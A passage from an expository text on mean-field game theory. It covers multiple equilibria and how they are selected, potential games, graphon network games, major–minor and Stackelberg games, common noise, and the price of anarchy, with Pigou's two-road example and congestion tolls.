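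A unique equilibrium can still be a poor prediction. With m₀ = 1, the equilibrium average is 10 at s = 1.9 and 100 at s = 1.99, so a small error in estimating s changes the predicted average tenfold. At s = 3, everyone wants to finish at three times the average. The equilibrium average is −1, so the target is −3, and they all cross zero because they expect the others to do so. If they forecast −1.1 instead of −1, the actual average is −1.15, and each further round moves the forecast farther from equilibrium.

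### A coordination game with three equilibria

Suppose people decide whether to join a messaging service. Joining pays the share x of the population who join, minus a cost of 0.4, and staying out pays 0. There are three equilibria:

- If nobody joins, joining pays −0.4, so everyone stays out.
- If everyone joins, joining pays 0.6, so everyone joins.
- If exactly 40% join, both choices pay 0, so nobody gains by switching.

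The sum in the Lasry–Lions condition is (x − x′)², which is positive. Guo and Laurière give a similar example with animals that are safest in a herd. If several places are tied for best, the herd can gather at any of them.

The equilibrium at 40% is unstable. If 41% join, the payoff from joining is 0.01, so more people join and the payoff rises further. If 39% join, members start to leave. When people revise their choices in response to current payoffs, the share who join therefore ends up at 0 or 1, and 40% is the tipping point between them. Even if everyone joins with probability 0.4, the share among 1,000 people will typically differ from 40% by about 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to start it moving toward 0 or 1.

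Both the outcome and the effect of a policy depend on where the population starts, or what people expect. A subsidy of 0.1 lowers the tipping point to 30%, which makes no difference if nobody has joined but leads everyone to join if 35% already have. A subsidy above 0.4 would make joining worthwhile even for the first person, and the government could withdraw it once most people had joined. An analyst who computed only the middle equilibrium would conclude that the 0.1 subsidy reduces membership from 40% to 30%. This is a reason to look for all the equilibria, and some algorithms can find several.

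In games of this kind, players find a higher action more attractive when others choose higher actions. *Submodular Mean Field Games* (2019) proves that equilibria exist for a class of these games without assuming monotonicity. This structure also helps locate the equilibria. If best responses vary regularly enough, repeatedly taking them from the lowest possible forecast leads up to the lowest equilibrium, here 0, and doing so from the highest forecast leads down to the highest equilibrium, here 1.

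### Potential games

In some games, all the players' incentives can be derived from one function of the mean field, called the potential. Guo and Laurière define a potential mean-field game as one in which transitions do not depend on the mean field and the population's effect on the reward for each state and action is the derivative of a single function with respect to the share of players in that state taking that action. If the game uses costs instead of rewards, moving a small share of the population into a state and action raises the potential at the rate of a player's cost there.

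Every minimiser of the potential is an equilibrium. Suppose ν is a minimiser, and a small share ε of the population switches to a policy that produces ν′. The potential changes by about ε times the change in a single player's cost from the same switch. Since the potential cannot fall, no player can lower their cost by switching. An equilibrium need not be a minimiser, because it only requires that no small shift lowers the potential to first order.

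The coordination game has the potential Φ(x) = 0.4x − x²/2, whose derivative is the net cost of joining. The potential is 0 when nobody joins, 0.08 when 40% join, and −0.1 when everyone joins. The two stable equilibria are local minima of the potential, and the unstable one is the maximum between them. The potential is lowest when everyone joins, but the equilibrium with the lowest potential need not be the best one for the players. If joining cost 0.6, the potential would be lowest when nobody joins, even though each player would earn 0.4 if everyone joined.

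If the potential is convex, every equilibrium minimises it. *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022) relates the two monotonicity conditions to two kinds of convexity. One can average two populations by taking half the players from each, or by moving every player halfway from their position in one to their position in the other. Lasry–Lions monotonicity corresponds to convexity under the first kind of averaging, and displacement monotonicity to convexity under the second.

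For the moving-target game with c = T = 1, the part of the potential that depends on the average is

Φ(m) = ½(m − m₀)² + ½(1 − s)m².

The first term of Φ is the cost of moving, and the second comes from the final cost. Both are convex if s ≤ 1. If s is between 1 and 2, the second term curves downwards, but the first curves upwards more strongly, so Φ still has one minimum. At s = 2, the curvatures cancel and Φ is a straight line, which is flat if m₀ = 0 and otherwise has no minimum. If s > 2, the only equilibrium is the maximum of Φ.

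### Which equilibrium large finite games select

When a mean-field game has several equilibria, the finite games it approximates may have only one. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) studies an example. Each player is in state −1 or +1 and chooses a rate a of switching to the other state, at a cost of a²/2 per unit of time. At the final time T, a player in state x incurs a cost of −m·x, where m is the average state, so players do better in the majority state.

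The mean-field game always has a single equilibrium if T is below ½ and always has three if T is above 2, leaving aside a population that starts entirely in one state. In between, the number depends on the initial average m₀. For T = 2, the final average M satisfies 4M³ − 3M = m₀. If 60% of players start at +1, so that m₀ = 0.2, the equilibria are:

| Final average M | Share finishing at +1 | Potential |
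|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 95% | −0.238 |
| −0.067 | 47% | 0.006 |
| −0.831 | 8% | −0.111 |

In the second and third, the initial majority becomes a minority because everyone expects it to.

In the finite game, players can see how many others are in each state. Cecchin and colleagues show that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for each number of players. In that equilibrium, a player who agrees with the majority of the others never tries to switch, so an initial majority never shrinks. As the number of players N grows, the equilibria converge to the mean-field solution that preserves the initial majority. This solution also minimises the potential. In the example, 95% finish at +1. The average difference between a player's path and the mean-field prediction is at most of order 1/√N, with a constant that grows without limit as m₀ approaches 0.

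The other two solutions are still ε-Nash equilibria of large finite games, provided players follow the mean-field strategy without reacting to the current counts.

If exactly half the players are expected to start in each state, there are two minimisers, one for each side. In simulations by Cecchin and colleagues, large finite populations moved to each side with probability ½, but their convergence proof does not cover this case. They cite François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom, who proved the same behaviour in a different game. The equilibria selected there are not the ones with the lowest cost for an individual player. Adding a random shock common to all players and letting it shrink to zero selects the same two equilibria in that game.

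Bayraktar and Zhang (2019), in *On non-uniqueness in mean field games*, analysed a variant in which players are penalised throughout the game for being in a different state from others. Players also switch states involuntarily at a rate η. There is one mean-field equilibrium if η is at least ½, but if η is lower, the number of equilibria can grow without limit as the horizon gets longer. When η = 0, the equilibria of the finite games nevertheless converge to a single mean-field equilibrium as the number of players grows, and in it players follow the majority.

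A natural conjecture is that finite equilibria of potential games always converge to minimisers of the potential. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026) report in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* that earlier work had proved this in only two one-dimensional examples. They prove it for a class of games in any number of dimensions. Players in these games steer towards a target that depends on the population's average, as in the moving-target game, but the target is bounded and the dependence can be nonlinear. For almost every initial average, the minimiser is unique, so the limit is too. They say it is still largely unknown which mean-field equilibria are limits of finite ones in general.

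*Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (Guo, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses functions that match the changes in each player's cost up to an error α. If α shrinks to zero as the number of players grows, limits of the minimisers of these functions are mean-field equilibria. The result covers only these minimisers, which are approximate equilibria, and does not show that players would choose them.

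The coordination game still has several equilibria when the population is finite. If payoffs depend on the share of others who join, then joining with probability 0, 0.4 or 1 is an exact equilibrium for any number of players. Players all choose once, at the same time, so they have no current majority to follow.

Another approach is to require an equilibrium to be robust to small mistakes. Campi, Di Persio and Zorzi (2026), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games*, consider populations in which every kind of behaviour has some probability of occurring by mistake and the mean field reflects those mistakes. An equilibrium passes if both a sequence of such populations and a sequence of exact best responses to them converge to it. They prove that at least one equilibrium passes under general conditions, and construct a game with two equilibria, only one of which passes.

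If joining the messaging service were free, mistakes would have the same effect. Nobody joining would still be an equilibrium, since joining an empty service gives a payoff of 0, but if even a few people joined by mistake, everyone else would want to join. But at a cost of 0.4, allowing for mistakes rules out none of the three equilibria. Even the unstable one survives, because everyone in it joins with probability 0.4, so the population already uses both actions. Graber, who selects equilibria by adding noise to players' movements and then shrinking the noise to zero, regards any such rule as a modelling choice.

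## Networks, dominant players and shocks that hit everyone

In the games so far, players are all of one kind, respond to the same population average, have negligible individual influence and face only their own shocks. Real populations break these assumptions. Factories and households use electricity differently, people listen to friends more than to strangers, a large utility can move the price by itself, and a heatwave reaches every home at once. Mean-field theory has a separate extension for each case. In all of them, players still choose a best response to a correct forecast, but what they have to forecast changes.

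### Several populations

If the players fall into a few distinct populations, each population can have its own mean field. Laurière defines a multi-population game in which a player's dynamics and costs depend on the player's own population and on the mean fields of all the populations. An equilibrium has one strategy and one mean field per population. Each strategy must be optimal for a representative player of that population, given all the mean fields, and each mean field must result from its own population's strategy. Players within a population are still interchangeable.

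The moving-target game with c = T = 1 can be extended in this way. Suppose the first population starts at 1 and wants to finish where the second does on average. The second starts at 0 and wants to finish on the opposite side of zero from the first. A player's expected final state is halfway between the starting point and the target, so the two average final states satisfy

m₁ = (1 + m₂)/2 and m₂ = (0 − m₁)/2.

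The solution is m₁ = 0.4 and m₂ = −0.2. A single overall average would not be enough to find it, because each population responds only to the other one.

With infinitely many players, a game with two populations can be rewritten as a standard mean-field game. Each player's kind becomes an extra part of their state that never changes, and the two mean fields become parts of one larger distribution. Laurière points out that the two models differ slightly when the number of players is finite. The standard model draws each player's starting state at random, so the number of players of each kind would vary, whereas a multi-population game fixes it. This difference disappears as the populations grow.

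### Uneven connections

Dividing players into a few populations is not enough if each player is connected to a different set of others. For large networks with many links, mathematicians use a graphon, a function W(u, v) that gives the strength of the link between any two positions u and v, both numbers from 0 to 1. With infinitely many players, the graphon replaces the table of links used to describe a finite network. W can also be used to generate random finite networks, by drawing a random position for each player and linking players at u and v with probability W(u, v).

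Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, studied the one-shot case. If the player at position v takes action e(v), the player at u responds to the weighted aggregate

z(u) = ∫ W(u, v) e(v) dv.

In a graphon equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the aggregate at their own position, and the actions together produce those aggregates. A mean-field game is the special case in which the graphon W is constant, so everyone faces the same aggregate.

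One of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples has two communities, which could be groups of students in a school. A quarter of the students belong to the small community and the rest to the large one. Two students are friends with probability 0.8 if they belong to the same community and 0.1 if they don't. A student who makes effort e has a payoff of −e²/2 + (1 + 0.8z)e, where z is the total effort of the student's friends divided by the number of students. The best response is e = 1 + 0.8z, so students make more effort when their friends do.

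All students in a community face the same aggregate, so only two efforts remain to be found:

e₁ = 1 + 0.8(0.2e₁ + 0.075e₂) and e₂ = 1 + 0.8(0.025e₁ + 0.6e₂).

The weight 0.2 is the small community's share of the population times its internal link probability, and the other weights follow the same way. The solution is an effort of about 1.33 in the small community and 1.97 in the large one, where students have more friends. A model with a single mean field and the average link probability of 0.54 would predict an effort of 1.75 for everyone.

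The largest eigenvalue of W, about 0.60 here, measures how strongly the network amplifies effort. The equilibrium is unique if 0.8 times this eigenvalue is below 1, as it is here. If the factor 0.8 in the payoff were above about 1.65, extra effort would encourage so much more effort that no finite level could be an equilibrium.

Parise and Ozdaglar also proved that equilibria on random networks drawn from a graphon approach the graphon equilibrium as the number of players N grows. If W varies gradually, the distance between the two is at most of order √(log N / N), with high probability. For community structures their bound shrinks more slowly, as the fourth root of log N / N. Much of that is because they measure distance by lining up the players by position and comparing efforts along the line. Among 250 students, the small community's share typically differs from 25% by 2.7 percentage points,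 so a few places on the line belong to the wrong community, even if efforts within each community are close to the prediction.

Under suitable conditions, the graphon equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium when the students know only the graphon and their own position, not who is friends with whom. A planner who wants to raise average welfare, say by offering tutoring, can do nearly as well with the graphon as with a standard targeting rule that requires the full list of friendships. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) considers a planner who does not know the graphon and has to estimate it from one observed network.

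### Graphon games over time

In a dynamic graphon game, each position has its own distribution of states, and the player at u faces the weighted combination ∫ W(u, v) μᵥ dv of these distributions. Optimality and consistency must hold at every position. Peter Caines and Minyi Huang developed a related version where each node of the network contains a population with its own mean field.

A continuum of players with independent random shocks creates a measurability problem like the one Shapley raised for one-shot games. Lacker and Soret (2022), in *A label-state formulation of stochastic graphon games and approximate equilibria*, avoid it by following one player whose position is drawn at random and stays fixed. As with several populations, the position becomes part of the state, and the game becomes a mean-field game. Most existing theorems still don't apply, because no noise acts on the position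 and costs may jump from one position to the next. Lacker and Soret therefore adapt the proofs to show that equilibria exist under fairly general conditions, and that the equilibrium is unique under a graphon version of the Lasry–Lions condition.

Applying the result to a given network requires a measure of how close the network is to a graphon. The cut norm measures this by comparing total link strength between two groups of players in the network with the total under the graphon. It is the largest such difference for any two groups, as a share of all pairs of players. Groups are compared because individual links can differ from the graphon even in a very large network. If any two players are linked with probability ½, each link is either present or absent, so it differs from W = ½ by ½ however many players there are, but about half of the possible links between any two large groups exist.

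Lacker and Soret proved that if a sequence of networks approaches a graphon in this sense, the graphon equilibrium provides approximate equilibria for the finite games. The networks can be weighted or directed, and they need not be random. The possible gain from deviating may differ from player to player, and without further assumptions only its average is guaranteed to go to zero, because a single unusual player barely affects the cut norm. For example, removing all of one player's links from a fully connected network of 1,000 changes the network by only about 0.002 in the cut norm, even though that player no longer interacts with anyone. *Graphon Mean Field Game of mutual holding* (2026) gives a similar average guarantee for a game in which players hold stakes in one another.

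*Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (Amini, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the discrete-time theory to games with finitely many states but a continuous range of actions, in which players respond to their neighbours' actions as well as their states. It proves that an equilibrium exists, and that it is unique under either a monotonicity or a contraction condition. For any positive ε and p, once N is large enough, at most a share p of the players can gain more than ε by deviating from the graphon strategy. This result requires the networks to approach a continuous graphon and nearby positions to have similar strategies, so it does not cover the two communities of students, whose link probabilities jump at the boundary.

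Amini and colleagues illustrate the model with traders who each want to sell an inventory. A trader loses money when the traders they are connected to sell, because this pushes down the price. All traders start with similar inventories, but the network soon makes them differ:

- If everyone is connected to everyone, all face the same selling pressure.
- In a star network, a core of 20% is connected to the other 80%, who are not connected to one another. Selling pressure is greater on the core, because it is exposed to four times as many traders. The traders split into two groups with different strategies and final inventories.
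- In a network with the strongest links near the middle, traders at the two ends feel almost no pressure, and the outcome is symmetric around the centre.

The star network violates the theorem's continuity conditions, so the theory does not guarantee the computed solution in that case.

*Risk-sensitive linear-quadratic-Gaussian graphon mean-field games* (2026) turns a graphon solution into strategies for N players in a simple way. It divides the line of positions into N equal intervals and gives each player the strategy for the midpoint of one interval.

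### When players have few neighbours

A graphon describes a dense network, in which each player is linked to a substantial share of the population. In many real networks, however, people have perhaps a dozen close contacts, whether they live in a village or a city of ten million.

Suppose each player independently chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and cares about the average choice of their neighbours. If the players stand in a ring and each has two neighbours, this average is 0, ½ or 1. Its standard deviation is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, whether the ring has 100 players or a billion. If each player had 5,000 neighbours, the standard deviation would be 0.5/√5,000, or about 0.007. The average over the whole ring is predictable when the ring is large, but no player responds to it.

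Suppose a player incurs a penalty of 1 whenever the neighbours' average exceeds 0.6. A mean-field model predicts an average of exactly ½ and therefore no penalty. With 5,000 neighbours this is practically correct, since the average would have to be 14 standard deviations above its expected value to exceed 0.6. On the ring, both neighbours choose 1 a quarter of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.25, however many players the ring has.

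So the number of neighbours has to grow, but it can grow much more slowly than the population. In a population of a million, for example, each player might have 1,000 random neighbours, or 0.1% of the population. The plain graphon of such networks tends to zero as links become rarer, but Lacker and Soret divide the link strengths by the probability of a link. The rescaled network then approaches the constant graphon W = 1, and the ordinary mean-field game is the right limit. This works for random networks in which every pair of players is equally likely to be linked, as long as the average number of neighbours grows without bound. Christian Fabian, Kai Cui and Heinz Koeppl have extended the discrete-time theory to sparse graphons, which can also describe networks with a few highly connected players.

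If the number of neighbours stays bounded as N grows, a limit based on local convergence replaces the graphon. Local convergence concerns the network within a few steps of a randomly chosen player. In many families of networks, the probabilities of the possible surroundings converge as N grows. A large ring looks like an infinite line from any player's position. A large random network with two links per player on average looks like a branching tree in which the number of neighbours varies, and about 14% of players have none.

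The local limit describes the network well, but the game on it is much harder to solve. A player's surroundings remain random, so a good strategy depends on the neighbours' current states as well as the player's own. Those neighbours respond to their own neighbours, and so on. A single player's influence is also not negligible, because on the ring each player contributes half of what each neighbour responds to. The problem therefore no longer reduces to one player facing a fixed forecast.

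In an earlier study, Lacker and Soret solved for the equilibria of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs on networks that look the same from every player's position. The equilibrium strategies depend on the states of all the players, but the dependence between two players weakens with their distance in the network. The mean-field game was the correct limit only when each player's number of neighbours grew.

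### A player who stays large

Even in a huge population, one participant, such as a central bank, an electricity company or a government, may have a large influence on all the others. Mean-field models of this situation keep one large player and let the number of small players, N, go to infinity. They don't divide the large player's influence by N, because that would remove the most important part of the problem.

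In a major–minor game, one large (major) player and many small (minor) players are in a Nash equilibrium. Minyi Huang introduced such games in 2010, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Random shocks to the minor players average out, but shocks to the major player do not, so the mean field stays random even in an infinite population. Huang's solution adds the mean field to the states that players track. Each minor player then solves a problem involving only their own state, the major player's state and a few population averages.

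In a Stackelberg game, the large player is the leader and commits to a strategy first. The small players, called followers, observe this strategy and reach a mean-field equilibrium among themselves. The leader anticipates their reaction and chooses the strategy that gives it the best outcome.

A market with one dominant firm shows the difference. The dominant firm produces q₀ at no cost. A continuum of small firms produces Q in total, and producing q costs a small firm q²/2. The price is p = 100 − q₀ − Q. Small firms take the price as given, so each produces q = p, and Q = p.

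If the firms all choose at once, the dominant firm takes Q as given and maximises q₀(100 − q₀ − Q), which gives q₀ = (100 − Q)/2. If it commits first, it knows the small firms will respond to q₀ with Q = (100 − q₀)/2, so it maximises q₀(100 − q₀)/2.

| | Dominant firm's output | Small firms' output | Price | Dominant firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major–minor (Nash) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
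| Stackelberg | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 |

The leader produces more because this makes the small firms cut back, but this works only if the leader can commit to its output. Once the small firms had settled on 25, the leader would earn more by reducing its output to 37.5. If the small firms expected this, they would not cut back so far.

The distinction is subtler when the game unfolds over time. Laurière explains that one cannot hold the mean field fixed when checking whether a major player's strategy is optimal. In a Nash equilibrium, the major player takes the minor players' strategies as given, but these strategies may respond to what the major player does. If small firms plan to invest less whenever the dominant firm expands, the dominant firm has to account for how its decision changes the mean field. A Stackelberg leader also considers how the followers would change their strategies if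 it committed to a different one.

What the players can observe therefore matters much more than in a standard mean-field game. Suppose the small firms in the example see q₀ before they choose. If their strategy is to produce (100 − q₀)/2, the dominant firm's best response is to produce 50, so one Nash equilibrium now has the same outputs as the Stackelberg solution.

A Stackelberg game also requires an assumption about which equilibrium the followers will reach if there are several. The usual definition is optimistic and assumes they reach the one that is best for the leader, whereas a pessimistic definition assumes they reach the worst. In the earlier example of a messaging service that costs 0.4 to join, an optimistic government that wants everyone to join would offer no subsidy, since everyone joining is already an equilibrium. A pessimistic government would offer slightly more than 0.4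 to rule out the equilibrium in which nobody joins.

Researchers have applied Stackelberg mean-field games to problems in which a leader sets incentives, such as epidemic control, electricity demand and carbon taxes. Stackelberg and major–minor games are both considerably harder to solve than standard mean-field games. Laurière knows of no general numerical method for major–minor games in continuous time with continuous states.

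### Shocks that hit everyone

The mean field can be random even if no player is large, because some shocks, such as a change in interest rates or a rumour about a bank, affect everyone at once. Researchers call these shocks common noise.

In the moving-target game, common noise adds a second random term to each player's movement:

dx = a dt + σ dW + σ₀ dW⁰.

Unlike W, the common shock W⁰ is the same for everyone. Once the path of W⁰ is known, only independent shocks remain and the law of large numbers applies again. The mean field is therefore the conditional distribution of states given the common shocks so far. Because it depends on those shocks, a player can no longer calculate its whole path in advance.

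Strategies must now respond to the mean field as it changes. As in the solution of the master equation, players with r time left and a current average of mₜ steer towards the target

s·mₜ / (1 + cr(1 − s)).

In an example with c = T = 1, s = ½ and a population that starts at 1, players initially aim for 1/3. Without common noise, the average reaches 5/6 halfway through the game, and the target is still 1/3. If a common shock has pushed everyone up by 0.3 by then, the average is 1.13 and the target rises to 0.45, so players who stuck to their initial plan would aim too low.

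The average final state still has an expected value of 2/3, but its standard deviation is now about 0.82σ₀, however many players there are.

### How common noise selects an equilibrium

Common noise can reduce the number of equilibria, even though it makes the future harder to predict. Rinel Foguen Tchuendom (2018) proved this for a class of linear-quadratic games in which players respond to the population only through its average. These games can have several equilibria without common noise, but any amount of it leaves exactly one, provided that the effect of the average on players is bounded and changes at most in proportion to changes in the average.

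A variant of the moving-target game illustrates the result. Let c = T = 1, start everyone at 0, and let the target be four times the average final state, but never above 2 or below −2. Players cover half the distance to their target. Without common noise, there are three equilibria:

- Everyone expects an average of 0, aims for 0 and stays there.
- Everyone expects an average of 1, aims for 2 and gets to 1 on average.
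- Everyone expects an average of −1, aims for −2 and gets to −1 on average.

Common noise rules out plans that depend only on such a shared expectation. Players have to plan for every average the shocks might produce, and we can work out these plans backwards from the end. In the last third of the game, there is too little time for expectations to reinforce themselves, so by the contraction argument each current average leads to only one equilibrium. Without noise, the plans depend more and more sharply on the current average as we work backwards, until they jump. Common noise smooths this dependence, because a population just below zero may soon be above it. The contraction argument then also works for the stretch before, and we can repeat it back to the start.

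Vanishing common noise selects two equilibria in the related game that François Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom analysed in 2020. It does the same in the variant above, where the average ends near 1 or −1, each with probability ½. A tiny early shock pushes the population off zero, and the players then move further in the same direction because they expect one another to do so. If the population starts at 0.2 instead of zero, the three equilibria have averages of 1.1, −0.1 and −0.9, and vanishing noise selects 1.1.

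Here too, the players would prefer a different equilibrium. Ignoring noise, a player who stays at 0 has a cost of 0, while one who moves to 1 and misses the target by 1 has a total cost of 1. Large finite games select the same equilibria as vanishing common noise because the independent shocks of N players never cancel exactly. With σ = 1 and 10,000 players, these shocks move the average by about 0.01 over the whole game, which has much the same effect as a weak common shock.

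Uniqueness depends on the theorem's conditions. The original moving-target game, whose target is unbounded, had infinitely many equilibria when s = 2 and everyone started at 0. With common noise, it has no equilibrium in which the average has finite variance, because players amplify the earliest shocks without limit.

It also matters that players in these games respond only to the average. A common shock that shifts everyone equally changes the average but not the shape of the distribution. If players care about the shape, for instance because they want to avoid crowded places, several equilibria may remain despite such a shock. Laurière reports that adding a form of common noise also helps ensure that major–minor games have a unique and stable equilibrium.

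## The gap between equilibrium and the best collective outcome

Like the two prisoners who both confess, a population of millions can be stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. We can measure the loss by comparing the equilibrium with the best outcome a planner could achieve by choosing one strategy for everyone. Finding that strategy is the problem of mean-field control.

### The player's problem and the planner's problem

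Let J(π; ν) now be a player's expected cost from using strategy π when the population's mean field is ν, and let ν(π) be the mean field when everyone uses π.

| | What π minimises | The mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field equilibrium | J(π; ν̂) | stays at ν̂ while π varies, and ν̂ must equal ν(π) at the solution |
| Mean-field control | J(π; ν(π)) | changes with π |

The planner has to account for how a strategy affects the crowd, which a single player can ignore. Since the planner could always choose the equilibrium strategy, the planner's cost is never higher than the cost at equilibrium.

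*Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) defines the price of anarchy as the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the planner's cost. Carmona's lecture slides, *Mean Field Game & Mean Field Control*, add the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead. The distinction matters in games like the messaging service one, where everyone joining is both an equilibrium and the planner's choice, but in the worst equilibrium nobody joins and nobody gains anything. Those players only need to coordinate. In many other games, even the best equilibrium is inefficient because players ignore how their choices affect others.

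### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the classic example in 1920. Drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour, and the second takes x hours if a share x of the drivers uses it. The second road is never slower, so in the Wardrop equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour driving.

If a fraction x of the drivers takes the second road, the average time in hours is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers then need an hour and the other half only 30 minutes, for an average of ¾ of an hour. The equilibrium average is 1 hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Nobody is worse off than in equilibrium, but the even split is unstable, because a driver on the first road could save half an hour by switching. The switch would add half an hour in total to the times of the drivers already on the second road, but the driver who switches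 does not bear that delay.

With N drivers, the second road takes k/N hours when k of them use it. If k is below N − 1, a driver on the first road saves time by switching. The equilibria therefore have N or N − 1 drivers on the second road, with average times of 1 hour and 1 − 1/N + 1/N² hours respectively. For 100 drivers, the second average is about 0.99 hours, so the infinite model is a close approximation. For two drivers, it is ¾ of an hour, which is optimal.

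### How bad selfish routing can be

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that if the delay on every road has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road and a and b are nonnegative, the total delay in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. This bound holds for networks of any size, with any number of origins and destinations. Pigou's network reaches it, as does Braess's, in which an extra road slows everyone down.

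The proof compares the equilibrium with a network that carries half the traffic. One more vehicle on a road with load x is delayed by ax + b and slows the vehicles already there by ax in total, so it adds 2ax + b to the total delay. If x is the equilibrium load, then at load x/2 this added delay is ax + b, which is the delay each driver on that road has in equilibrium. In equilibrium, the routes that drivers use have equal delays, so halving the traffic on every road makes the added delays on those routes equal. The halved traffic therefore minimises the total delay for half the demand. Let C be the total delay in equilibrium.

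1. The halved traffic has a total delay of at least C/4, because halving x divides ax² by four and bx by two.
2. Adding the other half of the demand costs at least C/2, because its marginal cost starts at the equilibrium delay and only rises from there.

Any routing of the full demand therefore costs at least ¾C.

The gap between equilibrium and the best outcome has no upper limit if delays can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic. Suppose the second road in Pigou's example takes xᵖ hours when a fraction x of drivers use it. In equilibrium everyone still uses that road and takes an hour, but when p is large, the planner can greatly reduce the average travel time by diverting a few drivers.

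| p | Planner's share on the second road | Average time | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05 | 18 |

As p grows, the average time under the planner tends to zero and the ratio grows without bound. Roughgarden and Tardos found a different guarantee. If delays are continuous and never fall as traffic rises, the total travel time at equilibrium is no more than under the best routing of twice as much traffic.

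The 4/3 bound requires each driver to be individually negligible. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, compares it with the bound for finitely many players with linear delays, which is 5/2. Both bounds are exact, and three users are enough to reach 5/2. They share six machines, h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the delay on each machine equals its number of users. User i needs either hᵢ and gᵢ, or gᵢ₊₁ and the two h machines other than hᵢ (with g₁ following g₃). If all choose the first option, each has a delay of 2. If all choose the second, each has a delay of 5. A user who switched alone would still have a delay of 5, with 3 on hᵢ and 2 on gᵢ, so this is an equilibrium. If each user is replaced by a crowd of tiny users with the same total weight, one of them could switch and face a delay of only 2 + 1 = 3, so everyone choosing the second option is no longer an equilibrium.

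### Games that unfold over time

The moving-target game has no upper limit on the price of anarchy, although its costs are only quadratic. Take c = T = 1, no noise, and everyone starting at 1. A planner who brings everyone to m incurs ½(m − 1)² for the movement and ½(1 − s)²m² for missing the target, so the best choice is m = 1/(1 + (1 − s)²). The equilibrium has m = 1/(2 − s), and the price of anarchy works out as

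1 + s²/(2 − s)²,

except at s = 1, where both costs are zero.

At s = ½, players finish at 2/3 at a cost of 1/9 each, while the planner would have them finish at 0.8 at a cost of 1/10 each. A player who finishes slightly higher raises the average and therefore the target, which brings the target closer to everyone else. Players ignore this benefit to others and finish too low. At s = 1.9, they follow one another up to 10, at a cost of 81 each. The planner would have them finish at 0.55 at a cost of 0.22 each, about 1/360 as much.

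Carmona and colleagues analysed a much larger class of linear-quadratic games, with running costs and players who may also respond to the average action. They derived an exact formula for the extra cost of equilibrium. The formula takes the squared difference between how strongly the players and the planner steer the population's average, weights it by the square of that average, and adds up the result over time. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 only if the players and the planner steer the average identically throughout.

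Equilibrium is rarely efficient. Suppose players respond only to others' states and the population's average does not directly push anyone's state. If that average does not start at zero, equilibrium is efficient only when the target in each crowd-dependent cost is either zero or the average itself. The moving-target game fits this pattern and is efficient only at s = 0 and s = 1. At s = 0 the others don't affect anyone's costs, and at s = 1 the average player is already on target, so a small shift in the target does no harm overall.

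Carmona and colleagues also found that the price of anarchy tends to 1 as effort becomes very heavily penalized, since even the planner can then do little. The price of anarchy stays above 1 when a player's own effort has almost no effect on their own state but the average effort still affects everyone. Each player then has almost no reason to make an effort, although everyone would benefit if all did.

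Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, asked which games have an efficient equilibrium from every starting distribution. The planner's backward equation is the player's Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation with one more term, which measures how a player's presence at a given position changes the other players' costs. For games in which the crowd's effect on costs is separate from the cost of moving, and which have no final cost, they proved that this term must be zero for every position and every distribution. Equivalently, the players' incentives must come from a potential equal to the average crowd cost. Pigou's example fails this condition because the drivers' equilibrium minimises the potential x²/2 + (1 − x), while their average time is x² + (1 − x).

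Cardaliaguet and Rainer write that the required structure is "seldom encountered in practice". Costs that add up over pairs of players have it only if the players do not really interact. A cost that depends on the population but falls equally on everyone, as air pollution might, also lacks it. No player can noticeably reduce such a cost, so nobody tries to in equilibrium.

Cardaliaguet and Rainer measure inefficiency by the difference between the players' equilibrium cost and the planner's cost, because they consider the ratio to have little meaning in their setting. The moving-target game shows one problem with ratios. Noise with σ = 1 adds 0.35 to both costs. At s = ½ this lowers the price of anarchy from 1.11 to 1.02, although the difference between the costs is unchanged. Cardaliaguet and Rainer bound the difference from below by a multiple of the fourth power of the size of the term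 that players ignore and, under convexity assumptions, from above by a multiple of that size. The constants depend on the game, so there is no universal limit comparable to 4/3.

### Tolls

Voluntary cooperation by part of the population can reduce travel times, but it is hard to sustain. Laurière reviews models that mix cooperative and selfish groups. In Pigou's example, suppose a quarter of the drivers agree to minimise their own group's average time. They do best by sending half their members down the first road. The selfish drivers all take the second road, which now takes 0.875 hours, while the cooperators average 0.94 hours. Both groups gain on average, but the selfish drivers gain twice as much, and each cooperator on the first road would save time by leaving the group.

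A toll can charge drivers for the delay they impose on others. One more vehicle on a road with delay ℓ(x) at load x adds ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x) to the total delay, but its driver experiences only the first term. A toll equal to the second term makes drivers face the full marginal cost. When total delay is convex in the load, the optimal traffic is exactly the equilibrium drivers would reach if each road's delay equaled its marginal cost, which Roughgarden and Tardos recount was known in the 1950s.

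In Pigou's example the toll is x, so the second road costs each driver 2x in time and money together. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when 2x = 1, which restores the even split. Drivers on the second road spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half hour, so before any refund every driver is as badly off as without the toll. The entire gain of ¼ per driver is in the toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if they get that revenue back in some form.

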